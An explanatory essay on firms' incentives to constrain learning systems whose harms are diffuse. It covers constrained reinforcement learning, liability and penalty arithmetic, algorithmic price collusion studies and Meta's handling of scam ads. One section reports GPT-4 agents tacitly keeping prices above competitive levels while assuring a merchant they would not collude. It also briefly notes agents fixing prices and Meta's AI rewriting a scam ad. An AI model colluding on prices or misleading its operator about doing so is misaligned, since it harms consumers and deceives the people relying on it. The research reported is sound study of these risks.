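# Whether firms have incentives to constrain learning systems when the harms are diffuse and hard to detect

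## When it pays a firm to constrain a learning system

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Firms use such systems to set prices, choose advertisements, rank posts, screen job applicants and write text and code. The owner trains the system to get better at something that earns money, but some of what it learns can hurt people who are not the firm's customers. Economists and lawyers ask when the firm gains by preventing that harm, and when someone else has to force it to do so.

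Tools such as GitHub Copilot complete code that a programmer has started. The legal scholar Noam Kolt pointed out in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2024 that these tools can produce code with bugs and security holes, and that they do so more often when the code they start from already contains some. These flaws harm the programmer a little, but they do more harm to the people who later use the finished program, who never bought the tool and may not know it exists. The tool's maker could add a filter that blocks suspect completions, but programmers would then get fewer suggestions, and some would probably switch to a rival's tool.

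A cost that falls on people other than the firm and its customers is an externality, and it does not enter the firm's accounts. The harm here is also diffuse, spread so thinly that each victim loses or knows too little to complain or sue. Kolt gives several reasons why users of bad software would seldom recover anything from the toolmaker. They would struggle to attribute the loss to the tool, since the engineer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Small individual losses make it hard to organise a joint claim. A single flaw in widely used software could also do more damage than any one company or insurer could pay for.

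The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that grew out of an intergovernmental summit in 2023, makes the same point about AI in general: private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. It doesn't estimate how much less. Whether it pays a particular firm to constrain its system depends on that amount, so it helps to set the decision out as arithmetic.

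### What a constraint is

A constraint is a restriction built into a learning system that rules out some profitable behaviour. It may be a hard limit, a penalty in the system's objective or a filter on its outputs. The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts so as to collect more of it. The system ends up with a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Without a constraint, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. With one, training keeps a second running total, the side cost C, and solves this problem:

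maximise E[reward] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E means the expected value, and d is a limit that somebody has to choose. Eitan Altman gave the standard treatment in 1999, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. The problem also has an equivalent form with no separate limit:

maximise E[reward] − λE[C]

λ (lambda) is a price on each unit of side cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to find it. The system learns from the penalised reward, then the training procedure raises λ if the side cost is above the limit d or lowers it if the cost is below, and the system learns again. Once λ settles, it equals the profit the firm gives up for the last unit of tightening. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain and colleagues,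 2019) proves that the two forms reach the same best value if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, works this through for a simulated factory with a carbon limit. Making one unit costs 2 and emits 3 tons with dirty energy, or costs 5 and emits half a ton with clean energy. Switching a unit to clean energy therefore costs 3 and saves 2.5 tons, which is 1.20 per ton. This equals the exact λ when the limit is 30 per cent of what the most profitable unconstrained policy would emit. That policy earns 273.0, and the best constrained policy earns 186.4. A system that learned by trial and error did slightly worse in both cases, earning 257.8 and emitting about 99 tons without the limit, and earning 178.4 and emitting about 28 of the permitted 31 tons with it. Its λ settled at 1.40, somewhat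 above the true price of 1.20.

So the limit costs this factory nearly a third of its profit. The method also requires a way to measure the harm. Rawat's factory can count its tons exactly, but the maker of a code-writing tool cannot put C into the training until someone has found a way to count security holes, and a harm that nobody records has no C. The definition also limits only an average, so a system can satisfy it and still do serious damage on a bad day. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish such limits from those that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a self-driving car and the vehicle ahead. Limits of this second kind are stricter and harder to learn, and engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter.

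### The firm's test

Let L be the profit that the firm loses by adding the constraint, and H the outside harm that the constraint prevents. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that someone notices the harm, traces it to the firm and gets it punished. F is the penalty in that event, and R is what the firm gains in reputation and retained customers by adding the constraint. A firm that cares only about profit adds it if

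L < pF + R

while society as a whole is better off with it if

L < H

The harm H does not appear in the firm's line. It can affect the decision only through p, F and R, and a diffuse harm has little effect on them.

Suppose the constraint costs the firm $20m and prevents $100m of harm to outsiders. The detection probability is 2 per cent, the penalty is $100m and the reputational gain, R, is $3m. The expected penalty, pF, is then $2m. The firm would gain only $5m from spending $20m, so it doesn't adopt the constraint, and outsiders bear the $100m of harm. (Meta weighed expected fines against revenue from scam advertisements in a similar way, as described in the section after next.) With everything else held fixed, the firm would adopt the constraint if the penalty rose above $850m, the detection probability above 17 per cent, or R above $18m.

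Law and economics has a standard remedy for a low detection probability, which is to raise the penalty to H/p. The reasoning goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and size of the punishment, so that a heavier punishment can make up for a smaller chance. Steven Shavell carried this way of thinking into the law of accidents. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, then applied it to the sums that American courts award on top of compensation: courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example H/p is $5bn, fifty times the harm. A 2 per cent chance of paying $5bn is worth $100m, so the firm now faces the whole of H. (Strictly, $4.85bn would do, because R already pushes the firm the same way.)

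The rule requires a court to know p, the chance that the firm is penalised, but when a harm is hard to trace, p is mostly a guess. If the court estimated p at 20 per cent, it would set the penalty at $500m. A firm that knew the true chance was 2 per cent would expect to pay $10m and would still decline to constrain the system.

It also requires a firm that can pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models parties that are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay in full the damages a court could order. In the model, such parties take too little care because harm beyond their assets costs them nothing. If the firm in the example has $800m in assets, a court can take at most $800m. Two per cent of that is an expected penalty of $16m, and adding R brings the total to $19m, still short of $20m. Raising the penalty on paper from $800m to $5bn would not change this. For a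 start-up with $10m in assets, the expected penalty cannot exceed $200,000, whatever harm it does. Shavell (2005) adds that judgment-proof parties also engage in the dangerous activity too often.

A firm can deliberately make itself judgment-proof. As the United States moved in 1990 to lift most limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and cargo owners began taking steps to reduce their exposure. In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) foresee something similar in automated businesses, such as a taxi company that puts each self-driving taxi into its own small corporation, with an algorithm handling the driving, bookings and billing. If one of the taxis does great damage, the victims can claim against a company that owns little more than a car. The threat of personal liability can deter human managers from some of the harm that a penalty on the company would not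 prevent, but a corporation with no human managers lacks that deterrent too.

Their preferred remedy is compulsory liability insurance with a minimum level of cover, which Shavell had also studied, along with minimum asset requirements. Private insurers would price the risk by charging safer firms lower premiums. Insurance deals with a shortage of assets but not with harms that never lead to claims, so it helps less when harm is diffuse. An insurer prices the claims it expects to pay. If courts award only the $100m of actual harm and the probability of detection is 2 per cent, the expected claim is $2m.

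In the current American debate, Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but disagrees that liability is a reason to do without regulation. By the arithmetic above, he is right about harms with a low p, while his opponents have a better case where victims know who hurt them and the firm can pay.

### A rival changes the price

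So far L has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on what competitors do. Suppose that two firms sell similar products, with these annual profits in millions of dollars, the firm's own first and its rival's second:

| | Rival unconstrained | Rival constrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm unconstrained** | 100, 100 | 120, 70 |
| **Firm constrained** | 70, 120 | 95, 95 |

If one firm adds the constraint alone, its profit falls from 100 to 70. If a common rule binds both firms, each firm's profit falls from 100 to 95. Most of the difference comes from customers who leave the firm that acts alone for its rival, whose profit rises by 20. A firm that says it cannot afford a safeguard may therefore be right about acting alone but greatly overstate what the safeguard would cost under a common rule.

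Writers on AI often describe this kind of competition as a race that the racers themselves would like to stop. Kolt quotes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind on how the prospect of relative advantage leads competitors to cut corners and take risks they would otherwise avoid. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. In the table, however, each firm does best by staying unconstrained, and the two are also better off together that way, at 100 each rather than 95. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The losses fall on outsiders, whom the table leaves out. Two such firms have no reason to seek an agreement on safeguards and some reason to lobby against one.

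An expected penalty too small to make either firm act alone can still give the industry a reason to accept regulation, or even to ask for it. Let x be the expected penalty, in millions, on any firm that stays unconstrained. Once x passes 5, both firms would prefer a common rule, because 100 − x is less than 95. But while x is below 25, neither will add the constraint voluntarily, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Between 25 and 30, each firm does best by copying the other. Above 30, each adds the constraint regardless. A public backlash that hit every unconstrained firm equally would have the same effect.

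### What learning changes

A factory owner deciding whether to filter a chimney faces the same inequality, but the owner knows about the smoke. A learning system can find a harmful strategy that nobody at the firm chose or has noticed. It tries variations and keeps those that raise the reward, even if they harm people in ways the firm doesn't measure. In legal terms, Armour and Eidenmüller argue, algorithms act in neither good nor bad faith and simply optimise the goal they have. They call the broader difficulty "dashboard myopia". Machine learning needs measurable outcomes, such as turnover or the share price, so a firm that relies on it comes to focus on what it can measure and easily overlooks external effects and long-term risks.

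They also see an advantage in automation. German law requires managers to act in the company's best interests, which is vague enough to leave them a good deal of discretion. Someone who writes a goal for an algorithm has to specify the period over which to maximise it, what to do when goals conflict, and which additional constraints to observe. That makes the trade-offs visible, and they suggest that the law could require any company run by an algorithm to keep its goals within a permitted range. They ask whether we would allow such a company to run a nuclear power plant if its main aim were a short-term rise in the share price.

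The suggestion assumes that a system with a well-specified goal will behave predictably, which is doubtful for today's large models. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a particular output, and that testing before release cannot reveal every failure. Armour and Eidenmüller themselves concede that an algorithm with an acceptable goal can still act unlawfully in individual cases.

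Studying what a system has learned costs a firm money and creates evidence. Suppose the firm with the $20m constraint could study its system's side effects for $1m, and that having the report in its files would raise the detection probability from 2 to 10 per cent. Its expected penalty would then be $10m. Adding R gives $13m, which is still less than the constraint would cost, so the firm would not add it. The firm would have spent $1m on the study and raised its expected penalty by $8m. If the report instead raised the probability to 20 per cent, the firm would add the constraint, and outsiders would avoid $100m of harm. But the firm would be $18m out of pocket after counting R, compared with an expected penalty of $2m without the study. In either case, a firm that thinks ahead does not commission the study.

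Company law adds to a firm's reasons not to look for harm. Under the Delaware decisions that Armour and Eidenmüller discuss, directors must ensure that the firm has some system for reporting problems, and must act if it raises a "red flag". Directors are liable only for failures bad enough to call their good faith into question. A board with a minimal reporting system that raises no red flags is therefore fairly safe from liability. Armour and co-authors have argued that a duty framed this way gives directors little incentive to take compliance seriously. Proposals for mandatory testing, which a later section examines, aim to remove the firm's choice about whether to look.

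### The case that firms already have reason enough

Many people in business would say that this underrates R. A company with a bad reputation loses customers. Business customers may be more demanding than the public, since a bank or hospital that builds on another firm's learning system can be held responsible for what the system does. Advertisers do not want their brands beside fraud or abuse, and skilled engineers can choose to work elsewhere. If these pressures together are worth more than $18m to the firm in the example, it adds the constraint without legal pressure.

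There is evidence that such pressures reach management. Slee (2019), in *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI*, observed that after a series of scandals the large platform companies recognised that they needed a reputation as responsible stewards to avoid a costly backlash. They published principles, set up ethics boards and paid for research on fairness. He adds that standards requiring expertise and investment keep smaller competitors away, a motive that the firm's test leaves out. A large firm may profit from a constraint because it hurts rivals more, in which case L is smaller than it looks and may even be negative.

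Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of this was voluntary, so firms do sometimes add constraints without the prospect of a fine.

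But a biological attack is nearly the opposite of a diffuse harm. It would be conspicuous, investigators would look hard for its origin, and a company whose model had helped would face ruin. This visibility makes R large and might make p large too. With diffuse harm, both tend to be small, since customers cannot punish what nobody has noticed. The voluntary measures are also hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that they are effective in the long term. Slee's platforms were accused of branding that did not match their algorithms, and outside audits found faults that internal checks had missed.

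Reputation constrains a firm best when the person harmed is also the customer, or can easily reach the customer. Business customers ought to be the strongest case, since a bank that buys a code-writing tool has good reason to want secure code. Kolt doubts that this is enough, because the engineers who use the tool may be unable to judge how secure its output is, and will then pay no more for a safer tool. Better testing would weaken that objection where the bank's own systems are at risk, but it would give the bank no new reason to pay to prevent losses to strangers.

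## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers increasingly use software to set their prices. Chen, Mislove and Wilson studied more than 1,600 of Amazon's best-selling items and found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Some pricing programs follow rules that a person wrote, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by a cent. Others are learning systems, which adjust prices according to the profit they bring in. In simulations, competing learning systems often end up charging well above the competitive price, though nobody programmed them to do so.

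In tacit collusion, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The harm falls on the firms' own customers, so it is not strictly an externality, but it is just as diffuse. Each customer loses a little and cannot avoid the loss by switching sellers, because the rival's price is high too.

### How two programs come to hold prices up

The current debate goes back to a simulated-market experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two pricing programs competed for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Each was a Q-learner, a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of how much every possible price is worth.

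Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 at the end of the formula stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If each firm simply does the best it can against the other's current price, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The programs choose from 15 prices, running from just below the first figure to just above the second.

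At the start of a round, a program looks up the two prices from the round before. That pair is its state, and 15 prices for each firm make 225 possible states. The table has a row for each state and a column for each price, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of what charging that price in that state is worth, future profits included. The program normally picks the price with the highest value in the current row. It then observes its profit and revises the one cell it used:

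new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the new state)

The 0.15 is the learning rate, and the 0.95 is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this one's. Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last time, and the cell for charging 1.78 again holds 6.000, the highest value in its row. Both firms charge 1.78 again, and each earns 0.32. The cell rises to 6.003, and the other 3,374 cells stay the same.

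The program also explores, because it would never learn about other prices if it always picked the one it currently rates best. It starts by choosing prices at random, and the chance of a random choice shrinks with every round. In the main experiment, that chance is still 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2 per cent after a million.

As exploration dies away, the programs settle on prices well above 1.47. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the share of the possible gain from collusion that the firms captured:

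Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ averaged 85 per cent across 1,000 sessions with two firms. It was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.32 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 0.35. In the next round, the rival drops to about 1.54, the first firm sets a similar price, and each earns roughly 0.25. The first firm therefore gains 0.03 in the round when it cuts its price and loses 0.07 in the next round alone. Both programs then raise their prices back to the earlier level, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

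Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then forgive them, which is how economists think human cartels hold together. Two further tests support this conclusion. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish price cuts, made only small gains above the competitive level. Lowering the weight on the next round's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, reduced Δ to 16 per cent.

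### Punishment or ignorance

Other economists doubt that punishment keeps the prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the temporary fall in prices after one program undercuts the other. They then switched learning off and forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut. They also matched the programs with a scripted opponent that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price for ever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut this opponent, ending a profitable arrangement.

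Their most damaging result is that undercutting is profitable when done well, and the programs had not learned to do it. A one-round price cut followed by a return to normal was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as in the original experiment. But the best possible plan against each frozen partner would have raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

Calvano and colleagues argued that the recovery in prices is not purely mechanical, because after a small forced cut both programs lower their prices further before recovering, which would not be expected of a system that simply drifts back to its resting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reply that in nine pairs out of ten, all 225 states lead back to the same prices, so a return would follow any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers produced a return 70 per cent of the time. This explains the return fairly well,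 but leaves open why prices so often pass through low levels on the way back.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove how ignorance of this kind can lock a price in. Suppose that exploration stops at some round. From then on every firm charges the high price for ever if two conditions hold for each of them:

1. In the current state, and in the state where everyone has just charged the high price, the high price has the largest value in the row.
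2. In the second of those states, no other price has a recorded value above π/(1 − δ), where π is the profit at the high price and δ is the weight on the next round. This is the value of charging the high price for ever. In the example it is 0.32/0.05, or 6.4.

Each round then confirms the value of the high price, and no firm revises its estimates for other prices. This can happen even when undercutting would be profitable. If a firm's table records too low a value for a price cut, the firm never makes the cut that would correct the mistake.

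They also show that this can happen to programs that start with every cell at zero. If every random choice during exploration happens to be the high price, the cells for undercutting stay at zero and the programs keep choosing the high price. The probability they can guarantee is at most 1 in 50,625 for two firms and 15 prices, because it covers only this one path. The result proves that lock-in is possible, but it doesn't measure how often lock-in happens. The theorem also holds for the competitive price if that price yields some profit, so luck in the early rounds partly determines which price a market settles on.

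Because the conditions must hold for every firm, the market leaves the high price if a single firm uses a different rule that ranks another price first. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw something similar when they paired programs from separate training runs with learning turned off. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The effect may not last if the programs can still learn. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs with learning left on, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, but recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

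### A constraint that a firm could choose

If prices stay high because pricing programs lack information about untried prices, a designer can supply some of it. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned. In their basic market, two firms sell identical products that each cost 2 to make, and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Suppose firm A charges 7 and firm B charges 8, so B sells nothing. If B uses the first type of program, it records only that 8 earned nothing. The second type also calculates that 6.90 would have earned 4.90, and updates its value for 6.90 as though it had charged that price.

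When the programs maximized only current profit, those that updated their estimates for prices they had not tried soon reached the competitive price, while the others settled far above it. When future profits counted too, these updates still lowered prices a good deal, but not to the competitive level. A firm can make such updates without a full model of its customers. Programming in only the rule that a lower price sells at least as much as a higher one brought prices down sharply, and it worked much better than extra exploration.

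A firm could adopt such a design as a deliberate constraint. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a firm that cuts its price to 1.47 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns 0.33, slightly more than when both charge 1.78. It loses only when the rival follows and both earn 0.22, about 31 per cent less than they earned at 1.78. Both firms end up at the competitive price whether or not a common rule requires the design. Such a rule would therefore not reduce the cost, as it would for the safeguards in the previous section, and the firms have no reason to ask for one.

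Asker and colleagues doubt that real pricing software is as limited as a basic Q-learner, which learns only about the prices it has tried, since even a shopkeeper who sees demand at one price can guess something about demand at another. If they are right, the standard simulations overstate the problem. But a firm that saw its margins fall after its software got better at judging untried prices would have a motive to go back to the old version.

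### Are the simulations too slow for real markets?

Q-learners take 850,000 rounds on average to settle in a typical version of the original experiment, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in 2022 that this is too slow to be a credible threat. They also asked why a firm would choose a Q-learner if a rival could exploit it during training.

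Calvano and colleagues conceded that the time the programs take to learn was an open issue, but pointed out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm can train its software in simulation first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) makes the same point about advance training, and cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software report self-learning algorithms. Advance training may not help much, however, because the programs did badly with unfamiliar partners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that designers can speed up the learning without building economic assumptions into the program.

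The simulated markets are also very simple, and changing their details can change the results. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave their programs 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers also bid against each other for advertising space, and under some conditions their algorithms settle on prices below the competitive level. Colluding on bids lowers the sellers' advertising costs, and the saving can outweigh the pressure to raise prices.

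*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that software much simpler than Q-learning can also push prices up, without punishing rivals that cut theirs. This software estimates demand from past sales and then sets the most profitable price based on that estimate. Prices can rise, for example, when the estimate leaves out competitors. If rivals tend to raise their prices at the same time, a firm loses few customers when it raises its own, so the software estimates that customers hardly care about price.

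### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) had detailed price records but no list of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to a rival. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as having better managers. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its whole brand, which an individual station does not control.

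Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations with a local competitor. If the software had raised margins just by estimating demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without one. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. That fits the theory that a high price can last only if every firm's program favours it.

The study cannot show whether the programs were learning or what they learned, and it probably misidentifies some adopters. Software can also raise prices without tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) show that prices can rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. The German result for areas with one adopter doesn't fit that explanation well, so tacit collusion, whether learned or built in, remains the more natural explanation.

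### Language models as price setters

Slow training is not a problem with large language models, because they come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the market from the original experiment for 300 rounds. Each copy received its costs, the last 100 rounds of prices, and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the copies could not message each other.

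The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first included a repeated reminder not to undermine profitability, while the second included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first version, and total profits were close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without suspecting that the wording would affect prices.

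The models' notes offered a clue to the cause, since some of them warned against starting a price war. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by about as much. The high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Asked directly whether it would lead a seller into collusion, GPT-4 answered that it would not, so a merchant who checked in good faith would have been reassured. (A later section describes language-model agents that could exchange messages in a simulated business and fixed prices.)

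In real markets, competitors may well use models from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four providers. When all four sellers used the same model, sellers using Claude captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, those using Gemini 72 per cent and those using DeepSeek 24 per cent. Sellers using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

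Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Markets with two Gemini sellers were more collusive than the models' separate results would suggest, and markets with two Claude sellers were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee's results therefore qualify the idea that one firm unlike the others breaks the pattern, at least for software that can adapt to a newcomer within a few rounds. They also complicate liability. Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it, so a court looking for the firm that pushed prices up would miss the firms that profited most.

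### What the law reaches

American law against price fixing requires an agreement between competitors. If two firms each watch the other's published prices and independently decide to keep their own high, that is generally lawful, even when software makes the decision. The expected penalty for such prices is therefore close to zero, however much they cost customers, and a firm that made its program compete would give up profit to prevent something the law allows.

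Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, suggested in 2018 that the law should treat pricing strategies as collusion if they reward high prices and punish low ones. This rule would catch programs that behave as Calvano and colleagues believe theirs do. Chica and colleagues point out that it would miss cases where prices stay high only because the programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable.

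Antitrust law is easier to apply when competitors buy their pricing software from the same vendor. Harrington (2022) modelled an outside developer that designs a pricing algorithm and sells it to competing firms, and found that the developer's most profitable design raises the industry's profits and leaves consumers worse off. A firm that writes its own software gains by taking sales from rivals, but a vendor that also serves those rivals has less reason to build software that does this well, because one customer's gain is another's loss. No seller needs to ask for higher prices, but each has signed a contract with the same company and may be sending it private data, which a court might count as an agreement.

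In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords used the software to pool private data and coordinate their rents. They settled in November 2025 with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. Under the settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only once it is at least a year old. In effect, the government constrained a learning system without proving any harm. As of June 2026, several state attorneys general were still pursuing their own cases against RealPage and a number of property managers.

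California went further with AB 325, a statute that took effect in January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also lets plaintiffs start a case with less evidence of an agreement, although federal courts generally apply their own procedural rules and may not follow this one. The law would probably not cover two firms whose separately built programs learned to keep prices high, because the firms neither share an algorithm nor conspire.

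On 22 June 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action in federal court under California's antitrust law over Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system used in more than 70 countries. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), the defendants include Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart, and together run more than 1,700 stations in the state. The complaint alleges that they handed Kalibrate their pricing decisions and confidential data on costs and volumes. It also alleges that the software warns users against undercutting, and that a "restoration" tool helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at the same time. Two days after the filing, no judge had ruled on the case, and Kalibrate and the retailers had not responded to requests for comment.

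According to the complaint, one extra cent per gallon costs buyers across California $134m a year. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would lose $5, far too little to sue over alone. A class action solves this by combining the claims, but the drivers still have to prove an agreement.

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) think that legislators are targeting the wrong thing. They prove that a broad class of learning algorithms cannot make full use of past results without generating information that is valuable to the players. They read the recent statutes in California and New York as trying to suppress all such implicit exchange of information, which would also rule out algorithms that compete properly. The objection seems stronger against a general ban on learning from rivals than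 against AB 325, which still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

Hartline and co-authors have proposed a statistical audit of the data a pricing algorithm collects as it runs. It tests whether the firm could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals charged at the time. A program would fail if it kept charging 1.78 against a rival at 1.78 when 1.58 would have earned more in each round. The audit requires no evidence of an agreement or of punishment, and a firm could pass it by making its program learn what the prices it did not try would have earned.

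## Scam advertising at Meta: lost revenue against expected fines

Outsiders rarely see a firm weigh the cost of a constraint against the fines it would expect without it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a partial exception. Starting in November 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising, and their stories later won a Pulitzer Prize. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach".

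Meta's revenue was $164.5bn in 2024, almost all of it from advertisers. Scam advertisements cheat users, who pay Meta nothing, so their losses are an externality. Some victims lose their savings, a far larger harm than paying an extra cent for a gallon of petrol. But the scammer is often in another country, and victims have little hope of showing that Meta should compensate them.

### How a scam reaches its audience

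Advertisers bid for each user's attention in an automatic auction. Before the bidding, a classifier (a learning system that sorts cases into categories) estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95 per cent. If the estimate is lower but Meta still considers the advertiser a likely scammer, it charges the advertiser more to win an auction, a surcharge known internally as a "penalty bid".

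Another learning system chooses which advertisements to show each user based on that user's interests. Meta's staff noted that people who click on scams are therefore likely to see more of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system learns from clicks, and clicks alone do not distinguish a gullible user from a keen shopper.

Meta also offers software that rewrites advertisements. To test the company's defences, Horwitz placed advertisements promising a return of 10 per cent a week. They ran for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 users. Meta's software suggested ten variants, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It also offered to test them all and spend his budget on the ones that did best, which he declined. Meta's terms now make advertisers solely responsible for such edits, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads.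 From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). Scam victims may therefore have a claim only against an advertiser they cannot find.

### What a 95 per cent threshold implies

Any threshold trades honest advertisers blocked by mistake against scammers let through. Let q be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, b the cost of banning an honest one and s the cost of keeping a fraudulent one. Banning is the better choice if

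q × s > (1 − q) × b

which is the same as q > b/(b + s). For the threshold to come out at 95 per cent, b must be 19 times s. In other words, the rule suits someone who thinks it 19 times worse to ban an honest advertiser than to keep a scammer.

Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 advertisers a 90 per cent chance of being frauds, and its estimates are accurate. Then 900 are scammers and 100 are honest, and Meta bans none of them. There is a case for caution, since a small business may depend on Facebook for most of its customers, but a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to defend if s includes the victims' losses. The ratio is easier to understand if s includes only Meta's own losses from annoyed users and possible fines, minus what the scammer pays for advertising.

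The penalty bid gives Meta an option between banning suspected scammers and doing nothing. It resembles λ, the price on each unit of harm in the first section, except that Meta collects the price. Suppose an honest shop bids $8, a suspected scammer bids $10, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays $8. If Meta counts each of the scammer's dollars as 50 cents, the shop wins and pays $5. But a scammer willing to bid $20 still wins, and now pays $16 instead of $8. The penalty therefore reduces the number of scam advertisements Meta sells and increases what it earns from each one.

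Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, it worked as a constraint should, because Meta gave up some revenue to reduce harm. But the scammers who can afford the surcharge are probably those who take the most from each victim. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging the company more to advertise. Meta says it later cut ties with the firm.

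Meta also tolerated more violations from advertisers that spent more. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" received more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

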